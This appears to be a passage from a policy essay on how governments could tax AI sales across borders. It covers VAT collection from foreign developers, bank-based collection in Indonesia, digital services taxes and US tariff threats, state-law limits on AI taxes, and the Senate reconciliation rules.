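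AI could soon matter to these revenues. If a million Indonesians paid $20 a month before tax for a chatbot, VAT at 11% would raise $26.4 million a year. That is about 5% of what Indonesia collected from all its appointed digital sellers in the first 11 months of 2025.

### Why companies without a local office pay

Courts in the United States and many other countries generally refuse to enforce foreign tax claims. Governments can agree to collect taxes for one another, and a convention drawn up by the OECD and the Council of Europe provides for this, but the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, has opted out of the provisions on collection. A small country therefore has little direct power over an American company that has no office, staff or bank account in that country.

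Even so, large companies have good reasons to comply. Suppose a developer sells €100 million of subscriptions a year in a country with a 20% VAT. If it charges the tax from the start, its customers pay most of the €20 million. If it ignores the tax for three years, it owes €60 million plus penalties, and it can't recover the money from former subscribers. Its auditors will probably insist that it report the debt in its accounts. The country could also become able to collect the debt as soon as the company opens a local office or buys a local business.

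Tax is much easier to collect from a developer that already has an EU subsidiary. An EU directive on mutual assistance lets Germany ask Ireland to recover unpaid tax from an Irish company. The directive covers all kinds of taxes, so it would apply to a German excise on AI as well as to VAT.

These incentives are weaker for small companies that never expect to open an office abroad, and for companies that are hard to identify. A reseller of cheap model access may have no published accounts and may change its name if a tax authority finds it. Such sellers could undercut honest ones by the full amount of the VAT. Their evasion matters less for revenue if a few developers make most of the sales, but a high tax would help the evaders grow.

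### What a government can do when a seller refuses

Blocking a service is the most drastic response. The Indonesian government plans to block foreign digital platforms that don't comply, according to MUC, a tax consultancy. A threat like this can work against an AI company, as Italy found in a dispute over privacy. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI, which had no European office at the time, made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy, changed some of its practices and restored the service four weeks later.

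The suspension also hurt Italian users. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) estimated that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days. Output then recovered, and people made more use of tools to bypass the block. Many more businesses depend on AI now than in 2023, so blocking a major developer over a tax bill could cost a country far more than the tax. A threat to block a service is more credible if it has close substitutes.

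Governments can also collect the tax from whoever handles the payment. Since 2018 card companies in Argentina have collected VAT on payments to foreign digital companies that appear on a government list. Indonesia's new system, which officially began on 10 September 2026, applies to payments on which an appointed seller has not already collected VAT. PwC's *VAT collection procedures for cross-border digital transactions* describes how it works:

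1. When a customer pays a foreign digital company, the customer's bank or card issuer sends details of the transaction to Jalin by the time it authorises the payment.
2. Jalin has one day to confirm whether the payment is subject to VAT.
3. The bank collects 11/111 of the payment, which treats the price as already including the tax. On a payment of 111,000 rupiah, the VAT is 11,000.
4. The bank sends the money to Jalin within seven days of the confirmation, and Jalin has another seven days to pass it to the treasury.

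The customer's billing statement can serve as a VAT invoice if it contains the required details, so a business can still claim a credit. If the bank deducts the tax from the payment, as the formula implies, the seller receives 100,000 rupiah instead of 111,000. The seller could add VAT to its price if it collected the tax itself, so it has a reason to join the ordinary system.

Just before the launch, Finance Minister Purbaya Yudhi Sadewa said that the vendor had promised a lot of revenue but that he doubted this would be proven soon (Wildan, 2026, *SPP-TDLN Applied Gradually, Starting with State-Owned Banks*). The early results have been modest. By mid-November, only five banks and one financial technology company had joined, and officials were still working on the links between the payment data, Jalin's system and the tax authority's computers (Simamora, 2026, *Baru 5 Bank dan 1 Fintech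 Terintegrasi Sistem Pemungut PPN Digital*). Until most banks take part, customers can avoid the tax by paying from a bank that has not joined.

The EU instead uses payment data to find sellers who aren't declaring VAT. Since 2024, payment companies there have had to report anyone who receives more than 25 cross-border payments in a quarter. A tax authority can compare those reports with its VAT registrations and ask why a company with 40,000 German customers has declared no German sales. The seller, who knows what the customer bought, still calculates the tax.

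A bank can see that a customer paid Google €22, but it can't tell whether the money was for an AI subscription, online storage or a film. This hardly matters for VAT, because all three are usually taxable. But a bank collecting a special excise on AI would have to guess which payments were for AI, unless the seller offered nothing else.

| Who hands over the tax | How VAT uses this | Main difficulty for an AI excise |
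|---|---|---|
| Seller | Consumer sales | Small foreign sellers may ignore it |
| Platform | App stores | Most large business contracts bypass app stores |
| Business customer | Reverse charge | Without a credit, the customer gains by under-reporting |
| Bank or card issuer | Back-up where sellers don't collect | Payment data don't show whether the purchase was AI |

### Most of the money would come from businesses

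The experience with VAT would apply almost directly to an excise on consumer AI subscriptions, because the seller already knows the customer's country and files a return on the same sales. A few developers and resellers make most of the sales, so a tax authority could quickly find most of the sellers it needed. A 3% tax would also give them less reason to cheat than the 20% VAT that the large sellers already pay.

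Many recent proposals, however, would also tax business use. Suppose a foreign developer sells €100 million of AI to a country's consumers and €300 million to its businesses, roughly the split that Anthropic's sales figures suggest. VAT is 20%, and the business customers can all claim full credit for the VAT they pay.

| Customers | Sales | VAT declared | VAT left after credits | 3% AI excise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
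| Consumers | €100 million | €20 million | €20 million | €3 million |
| Businesses | €300 million | €60 million | €0 | €9 million |
| Total | €400 million | €80 million | €20 million | €12 million |

In this example, three quarters of the excise would come from business customers, and VAT on foreign digital services collects nothing from them. A government's success in collecting €20 million in VAT from consumers is therefore poor evidence that it could collect the €9 million in excise from businesses.

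The credit also gives businesses less reason to hide purchases. A company that buys €10,000 of AI under the reverse charge gains nothing by hiding the purchase, because its VAT and its credit cancel out. If a local supplier charges it VAT, the company wants a proper invoice because it needs one to claim the credit. Tax authorities can then compare the buyer's claims with the seller's return. A 10% excise with no credit would cost the same company €1,000, and both it and the seller might prefer to hide the purchase.

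Few companies would hide the spending altogether, because they would lose the tax deduction. If the company pays 25% tax on its profits, deducting the €10,000 saves it €2,500, which is more than the excise. It would be safer to record the expense as consulting or ordinary software. An auditor would then have to read the contract to find out what the company had bought.

Audits in Washington State give some idea of how much tax goes unpaid when businesses have to report their own purchases and get no credit. The state's revenue department estimated that registered businesses failed to pay roughly a fifth to a quarter of the use tax they owed, compared with 1% or 2% of the sales tax that shops collected from customers. Much of the shortfall probably comes from ignorance or carelessness rather than fraud. European banks, which already pay VAT on foreign services without full credit, may comply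 better, but they also have more auditors than most businesses.

The United States also has a small federal excise tax that works this way. The rate is 4% of premiums for casualty insurance and 1% for life insurance bought from foreign insurers, though some tax treaties waive it. The American who pays the premium generally sends the tax to the Internal Revenue Service. A similar tax could apply to AI bought from a foreign developer with no American office. It could be harder to collect, because a company may buy AI through dozens of software subscriptions, whereas an insurance policy is a single, clearly labeled contract.

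An AI excise on business use should therefore make the seller collect from businesses as well as consumers. VAT has business customers report the tax themselves, under the reverse charge, partly because most of them could claim it back, so the government loses little if one forgets. That reason doesn't apply if businesses can't claim the tax back. The buyer could still be liable when the seller fails to collect, which would let officials pursue a large local company instead of a small foreign one.

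### Who would claim to be a consumer?

Tom Steyer's proposed token tax in California was aimed at large companies' use of AI, not at consumers, a campaign spokesperson told Bloomberg Government. VAT falls on consumers, which gives customers a reason to claim to be businesses. Steyer's tax would instead give large companies a reason to claim to be consumers.

A business proves its status to avoid VAT, but it could avoid a tax on corporate use alone by not disclosing that status. Suppose a firm pays €20 a month for each of its 50 employees to use a chatbot, and corporate use is taxed at 10%. The firm could save €1,200 a year by reimbursing employees for consumer subscriptions, which would look to the seller like purchases by 50 ordinary people with different cards and addresses.

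A government could tax every sale unless the buyer proved they were a consumer, but millions of chatbot users would then have to supply that proof. A simpler rule would go by product instead of customer, taxing API access and company accounts but not individual subscriptions. Some workplace use would go untaxed, but the government would lose little revenue if most of it came from large API contracts, which a company can't easily replace with personal subscriptions.

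Irwin and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting their token tax to final consumption, like VAT. Their tax would therefore be much easier to collect from foreign providers than Steyer's or Casar's, but it would raise less revenue.

### Where does a multinational use its AI?

A multinational company may have employees in 30 countries using the same AI contract. The OECD's guidelines give the country where an office uses the service the right to tax it. If the company buys centrally and bills each office for its share, tax authorities can use those internal bills to determine where the service was used.

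Mistakes about where a business customer is located matter little under VAT, because most offices would get a credit for the tax whichever country charged it. They would matter more under an excise. Suppose a German manufacturer spends €100 million a year on AI, and Germany charges a 3% excise while Ireland charges none. If the manufacturer's Irish subsidiary signs the contract and employees in Germany use the models over the company's network, the group could save €3 million a year. The developer would see an Irish customer with an Irish address, paying from an Irish bank.

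The group would still have a reason to bill its German offices for the AI, because Germany taxes company profits at a higher rate than Ireland, so a deduction is worth more there. German law could apply the excise to that bill. The group might respond by combining AI with other services in a single IT charge, so officials would need the right to see how it calculated the total.

Better invoice data would help. Bloomberg Tax reports that the EU will require electronic invoicing and real-time digital reporting for cross-border trade from July 2030. Tax officials from around the world discussed similar systems and the implications of AI for VAT at an OECD meeting in January (OECD, 2026). If an Irish AI company's invoice to a German manufacturer reached the tax authorities within days, hiding the sale would be much harder. But a tax on AI would also require the invoice to identify AI separately,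 which VAT does not.

### A new tax needs its own definition and its own return

VAT works across borders partly because it is general. If a company sells an office suite with word processing, storage and an AI assistant for €30 a month, the VAT is the same whatever share of the price is for the AI. A 10% excise on AI would be 20 cents if the seller valued the assistant at €2, but €1.50 if the tax authority valued it at €15. Countries that adopted an excise could each divide the price differently.

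The One Stop Shop also handles only VAT. A German excise on AI would need a separate return, and if ten other EU countries did the same, a developer might have to file in all eleven. OpenAI or Google could easily afford that, but a start-up with a few hundred customers in each country could not, and would probably stop selling there, sell through a larger platform or ignore the tax. A common definition and a shared portal would improve compliance more than heavier penalties, but governments took years to agree on both for VAT.

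Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Government that countries should instead broaden VAT to cover the digital services it still misses. For consumer AI, this seems the better place to start. More than 170 countries have a VAT, according to the OECD's *VAT policy and administration*, and some 50 of them have not yet adopted rules for collecting it on digital services from abroad. In those countries, a shop may charge VAT on a notebook while a foreign developer charges none on a chatbot. Adopting the standard rules would let them tax the chatbot without having to define AI or count tokens.

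## Could law or trade retaliation stop a tax on AI?

Trade retaliation could stop some countries from taxing AI, especially those that sell a lot of goods to the United States. In 2025 it led Canada to drop a similar tax on digital companies, although Britain and France have kept theirs. In the United States, federal law restricts what states can tax but leaves Congress almost free to tax as it chooses. A tax also needs fewer votes in the Senate than most safety rules.

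### Two taxes on one advertisement

A digital services tax (DST) is a tax on the revenue that large digital companies earn in a country. Suppose a British shop buys £100 of Google advertisements aimed at people in Britain. The VAT is £20, which the shop can usually claim back. Google also owes £2 under Britain's 2% DST, and neither Google nor the shop gets a credit for that.

European governments wanted digital services taxes because companies such as Google and Amazon had large sales in Europe but little taxable profit there, according to *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026). A tax on revenue is harder to avoid by moving profits abroad, but companies owe it regardless of their costs. A 2% tax takes 5% of the profit of a company with a 40% profit margin, and 40% of the profit of one with a 5% margin.

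Britain's digital services tax covers search engines, social media and online marketplaces, but not ordinary chatbot subscriptions. A company pays only if it has more than £500 million of worldwide revenue from the covered activities and more than £25 million from British users. In September 2026 a group of British campaign organisations asked the government to extend the tax to AI companies, in a letter that Tax Justice UK published as *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026).

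If British customers spend $7.5 billion a year on AI, as in the earlier example about funding the AI Security Institute, a 2% tax would raise at most $150 million. It could raise much less under the present rules, because companies with low margins can use a different calculation, under which a company that makes a loss on the taxed activity owes nothing. Parliament would have to change that rule to collect much from OpenAI or Anthropic while they are losing money.

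### What the taxes raise, and who pays

Britain's digital services tax (DST) raised about £800 million in 2024–25, and Tax Justice UK cites a projection of more than £5 billion over the current Parliament. France's 3% tax raised about €750 million in 2024. Very few companies pay these taxes. The National Audit Office found that five groups paid 90% of Britain's DST revenue in the first year.

Those companies soon raised their charges. Google began adding 2% to the price of advertisements shown in Britain in November 2020, and Amazon also raised its fees for British sellers by 2%. In France, where the tax is 3%, Amazon added 3% to sellers' fees and Google added 2% to advertisers' bills.

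Customers may not bear the whole tax, even when they pay these surcharges. Google sells most of its advertisements by auction, so an advertiser with a fixed budget of £102 may bid only £100 to leave £2 for the surcharge. Google then bears the tax, even though the invoice lists the surcharge separately. AI developers mostly charge list prices, which customers can't lower by bidding less, so a surcharge on AI would probably cost customers more, at least at first.

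### From suspended tariffs to a 100% threat

The United States first responded with fairly small tariffs that it never collected. In 2019 it investigated France's tax under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. In July 2020 it announced a 25% tariff on $1.3 billion of French goods, such as handbags and cosmetics. If trade had not changed, the tariff would have raised $325 million a year, not far from the €375 million that France collected from its DST for 2020.

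The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2021) reached similar findings against Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. It announced tariffs on their goods and suspended those too. In late 2021 the United States cancelled all these tariffs after the countries agreed to give up their DSTs once a new OECD system let them tax some of the largest companies' profits. That system never took effect, so most of the DSTs remained.

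Donald Trump's second administration has been more aggressive. In February 2025 it ordered a review of foreign DSTs and considered a formal trade complaint against Canada, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration warns France and other nations*. Canada's 3% tax applied to revenue from 2022, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June, and Canada announced on 29 June that it would repeal the tax.

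Canada had a lot to lose from US tariffs. Its Parliamentary Budget Officer had estimated that the DST would raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about C$1.4 billion a year. Canada exports almost C$600 billion of goods a year to the United States, so an extra tariff of 0.25% would have raised as much as the DST.

| Country | Tax | US pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3% | Tariffs announced in 2020 but not collected | Tax remains |
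| Britain | 2% | Tariffs announced in 2021 but not collected; new threats in 2026 | Tax remains, but Britain is willing to discuss it |
| Canada | 3% | Trump broke off trade talks in 2025 | Government withdrew the tax before the first payment |
| India | 6% on online advertising, 2% on e-commerce | Tariffs announced in 2021 but not collected; new threats in 2025 | Both taxes ended by April 2025 |

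Giving up the tax did little to protect India from US tariffs. In August 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on many Indian goods to 50%, partly because India was buying Russian oil.

On 26 June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax (DST) on American companies, and said it would override existing trade deals, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). Britain sells about £60 billion of goods a year to the United States, 75 times its DST revenue. A tariff that high would end much of this trade.

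The president may lack the legal power to carry out such a threat immediately. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers. He then imposed a 10% global tariff under a law that limits it to 150 days. Section 301 sets no maximum rate, but it requires an investigation and consultations, which can take a year. A 1930 law allows tariffs of up to 50% on countries that discriminate against American trade, but no president has used it.

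A slower threat can still be credible. In April 2026 Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his office had drafted possible Section 301 actions on digital trade barriers (Hubacker 2026, *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*). In November the office ruled against 14 economies in Section 301 cases about excess manufacturing capacity (USTR 2026), so it can handle many countries at once.

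The United States could also retaliate against services. In December 2025 USTR warned the EU that American law permits "fees or restrictions on foreign services", as TMTPost's *U.S. Threatens to Use 'Every Tool' Against EU Digital Tax* reports. USTR named SAP, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral among the possible targets. A European tax on AI might therefore reduce Mistral's American sales.

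By August, Britain had signalled that it might reconsider its DST, according to *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026). By contrast, Tax Justice UK reports that Italy has expanded its tax and that France and Poland are considering similar steps. On the evidence so far, threats work best against countries that depend heavily on American trade, and a tax is easier to stop before it has raised any money.

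### Would a neutral tax on AI escape?

The United States objects to DSTs partly because of who pays them. France expected about 30 groups to owe its tax, mostly American and only one French. Its threshold of €750 million in worldwide revenue excludes most local rivals. French politicians often called it a tax on "GAFA", meaning Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. USTR also objected that DSTs tax revenue instead of profit, an objection that would also apply to a tax on AI sales.

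Suppose a country buys €1 billion of AI a year. Three American developers together sell €850 million of it, a local developer sells €100 million, and 50 local start-ups sell €1 million each. Only the American companies have worldwide revenue above €750 million. The table compares a 3% tax with and without that revenue threshold.

| Design | American companies pay | Local companies pay | American share |
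|---|---|---|---|
| Only companies above €750 million | €25.5 million | €0 | 100% |
| Every seller | €25.5 million | €4.5 million | 85% |

Removing the threshold ends the advantage that local competitors had over the American companies, though it doesn't reduce the American companies' bill. This should matter in a trade dispute, because the usual test for discrimination is whether a tax favours local companies over similar foreign ones. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on services apply that test, but only in sectors that a country has agreed to open. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019, so a country that won the initial ruling might still wait years for a final one.

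The United States uses similar language in its own deals. The agreements it signed with Malaysia and Cambodia in October 2025 bar DSTs that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". "In fact" covers a tax that doesn't mention nationality but has thresholds that only American companies exceed. South Korea has also promised not to discriminate against American companies in its digital policies, according to ITIF (2026).

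A neutral tax is harder to pass at home. In 2024 Italy's government proposed removing the revenue thresholds from its DST, which would have made even small Italian websites pay 3%. After local companies protested, parliament kept the €750 million threshold for worldwide revenue and removed only the smaller one for revenue in Italy. A government that wants a neutral AI tax will have to charge its own start-ups, or at least set the threshold low enough that many local companies pay.

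Even a neutral tax might not satisfy the White House. *Warehouse tax ‘dropped over fears of Trump trade war’* (Armstrong, 2026) reports a claim that the British government abandoned a planned tax on warehouses because it feared American retaliation. British retailers also use warehouses, so they and Amazon would presumably both have paid the tax. If the claim is true, the government thought that taxing a large American company could provoke a dispute even if British companies paid the same tax.

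VAT is a more encouraging precedent, because American companies still pay it on their digital sales abroad despite Trump's criticism. It applies to local and foreign sellers at the same rate and covers many products besides AI. An AI excise with no high threshold, shown separately on the customer's invoice, would also treat local and foreign sellers alike, but it would cover only AI. It would probably be safer than a DST and less safe than VAT.

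The United States would have a weaker case against foreign AI taxes if it also taxed AI. Chicago's 15% tax already seems to cover paid chatbots. If Congress passed Greg Casar's tax on AI revenue, American officials would find it hard to argue that a similar 3% tax in Germany was unfair. They could still use tariffs to protect American companies from paying twice.

### Customs duties on tokens

A country could in theory treat an answer from a foreign model as an import and charge a customs duty on it. Since 1998, WTO members have repeatedly agreed not to charge such duties on electronic transmissions. Their 2024 extension was to end by 31 March 2026, and ministers meeting in Cameroon that month failed to agree on another, so the worldwide ban appears to have lapsed.

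Many countries have made the same promise in separate trade agreements. The United States also wants a permanent ban, according to VATupdate's *US initiates review of other countries' imposition of Digital Services Taxes* (2025). A duty on foreign AI alone would therefore breach some countries' treaties, and it would be plainly discriminatory.

The ban never covered taxes that apply equally to local and foreign sellers. A 3% tax on every AI sale in Indonesia would be an internal tax, like VAT, even if foreign companies made most of the sales. The end of the worldwide ban therefore makes little difference to most AI taxes now under discussion.

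### Would countries act together?

Irwin and colleagues list a possible veto by "AI superpowers" among the objections to a token tax. A large group of countries would be harder for the United States to punish than one, because tariffs on all of them would raise American prices much more. But each country might prefer to let the others risk retaliation.

Suppose ten similar countries could each raise €300 million a year from an AI tax. If only one adopts the tax, American tariffs cost it €1 billion. If all ten adopt it, the United States imposes milder tariffs that cost each country €200 million, leaving each with a net gain of €100 million. But a country that stays out while the other nine adopt the tax might gain €150 million from exports and investment that the nine would otherwise have received. Each country would then prefer to stay out, and the group might never form.

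The countries could agree that the tax would start only after all ten had passed it. A country that stayed out would then gain nothing, so it would do better to join and gain €100 million. But any one of them could block the tax. The OECD's plan for multinationals had a similar weakness. It could take effect only if countries that were home to most of the affected companies ratified it, which in practice gave the United States a veto.

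The EU has the same problem. On 21 November 2026 António Costa, who chairs meetings of the EU's national leaders, revived a plan for an EU-wide DST to help fund its 2028–2034 budget. According to *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services* (Stanciuc, 2026), the tax would be 3% of revenue from online advertising, marketplaces and the sale of user data, and would raise about €5.9 billion a year. It would apply to companies with more than €750 million of revenue worldwide and €50 million of digital revenue in the EU. As drafted, it would not cover AI subscriptions, but it could cover advertisements shown in a chatbot.

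All 27 EU countries would have to agree to the tax. *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Spain, Denmark, Italy and France support a digital tax and Germany is open to one, but Sweden, Malta, the Netherlands and Ireland are reluctant. Ireland has reason to be reluctant, because it could lose more from US tariffs than it would gain from the tax. If the tax reduced national payments to the EU budget, and Ireland's share of those payments was 2%, Ireland would save about €118 million a year. It exported more than €70 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so an extra tariff of less than 0.2% on those goods would outweigh the saving.

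That calculation shows that Ireland might lose even if every country acted, whereas the ten-country example assumed that all of them would gain. Ireland also hosts the European headquarters of many of the companies that would pay. The other countries could offer Ireland a larger share of the money or promise to compensate any country that the United States singled out.

EU treaties also let a group of at least nine countries adopt a measure without the rest. Eleven countries tried this with a tax on financial transactions in 2013, but they never agreed on the details. The EU has made more progress on preparing to retaliate. Since the end of 2023 it has had a law that lets it respond to economic pressure from other countries, including by restricting their services, and no single member can veto its use. Costa's plan is still far from becoming law. EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed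 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* reports that ministers would take up the necessary directive in 2027.

A small coalition that starts with a neutral tax at a low rate seems more realistic than a worldwide agreement. The United States could respond by taxing members' goods, and it could also limit their access to advanced chips or models, a risk that is new with AI.

### What American states can tax

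American states have to obey federal law as well as their own constitutions. Ramzanali marks which levels of government could adopt each of his 34 taxes, and warns that some of their powers to do so are contested.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Congress passed in 1998 and made permanent in 2016, bars states and cities from imposing taxes that discriminate against electronic commerce. They may not tax an online service while leaving a similar offline service untaxed or taxing it at a lower rate. Suppose a state charges 5% on AI contract review but nothing on the same work done by a lawyer. The developer could argue that the services are similar, while the state would argue that software and legal advice are different products.

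Courts have not settled that question for AI. In 2019 an Illinois appeals court rejected a comparable challenge to Chicago's tax on streaming, partly because it did not consider streaming similar enough to live entertainment. A state would have a stronger case if it taxed AI at the same rate as other software, including software that customers install on their own machines. Virginia's tax on data centres is even less vulnerable to a challenge under this law, because it taxes electricity rather than an online sale.

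Maryland has tested how far a state can go. Its tax on digital advertising, which it passed in 2021, has rates that rise with a company's worldwide revenue:

| Worldwide revenue | Tax on Maryland digital advertising |
|---|---|
| $100 million to $1 billion | 2.5% |
| $1 billion to $5 billion | 5% |
| $5 billion to $15 billion | 7.5% |
| Over $15 billion | 10% |

A company with $20 billion of worldwide revenue therefore owes $1 million on $10 million of digital advertising in Maryland, while a newspaper that sells $10 million of printed advertisements owes nothing. In 2022 a Maryland judge ruled that the tax violated the Internet Tax Freedom Act and the Constitution. The state's highest court threw out the ruling in 2023 because the companies had not first used the state's tax-appeal process, so they had to start again in the Maryland Tax Court.

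A federal appeals court struck down a different part of the law in August 2025. Maryland had banned companies from passing on the tax through a separate charge on customers' bills, and the court held that the ban violated freedom of speech. Casar wants AI providers to bear his tax, but after this ruling a government would have trouble stopping them from adding an "AI tax" line to every invoice.

Other states could face litigation as slow as Maryland's. Federal law generally bars federal courts from blocking a state tax, so challenges go through state courts and can take many years. The state can usually collect the tax in the meantime, but if it loses, it may have to refund several years of revenue with interest.

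Congress could also override state AI taxes. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on many state AI laws, including taxes and fees that applied specifically to AI. It exempted reasonable fees that covered a state's costs and treated AI like comparable systems. New York's fee for supervising developers covers only costs, but it might still have been banned because only AI developers pay it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

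In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't cancel a state tax, but the federal government, unlike a private company, can ask a federal court to block one. A general sales tax that also covers AI is a less obvious target than a new tax on AI developers.

### A tax needs fewer votes than a safety rule

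The Internet Tax Freedom Act does not bind Congress, which has broad power to tax. The Constitution does bar Congress from taxing exported goods, and courts have not decided whether this protects an AI answer sold to a customer abroad. The limit would not affect a tax on American customers.

The main obstacle in Congress is political. Faivre and Cen think taxing AI has a significant advantage over regulating it because Congress could pass a tax through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

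The Byrd rule restricts what a reconciliation bill can include. A senator can object to a provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its other effects. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether the objection is valid, and overcoming it takes 60 votes. In 2021 the parliamentarian advised that a $15 minimum wage did not qualify, even though it would have changed federal spending. Applied to AI, the rule would probably work like this:

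| Provision | Could it pass by simple majority? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3% tax on AI revenue | Yes | It directly raises money |
| $100 million a year for federal AI testing | Probably | It directly changes spending |
| Requirement to keep token records for the tax authority | Probably | Officials need the records to collect the tax |
| Lower tax for models that pass a safety test | Uncertain | It changes revenue, but its main effect may be on how developers train models |
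| Mandatory testing before release | Probably not | Its effect on the budget is incidental |

The uncertain row matters most for governance. A 2022 law passed through reconciliation offers some support for it, because the law included a tax that was clearly meant to change behaviour. Oil and gas companies had to pay up to $1,500 for each tonne of methane they emitted above a set limit, and they could avoid the charge by reducing their leaks. But companies can measure methane, while a law that gave a discount for safe AI would have to name a test or an agency to design one, and the parliamentarian might see that as regulation.

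Congress can sometimes use spending to get around this limit. The 2025 proposal to block state AI laws qualified for reconciliation after senators made the restriction a condition for states to receive federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Supporters of oversight could similarly offer a tax credit to developers who let government testers examine their models. A credit large enough to matter would reduce the revenue from the tax, and a developer could still refuse the testing.

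If the president vetoes the bill, Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. Trump will be in office until January 2029 unless he leaves early. A tax that passes by a simple majority is also easy to undo. In 2025 a new majority used reconciliation to postpone the methane charge until 2034, before the government had collected any money from it.
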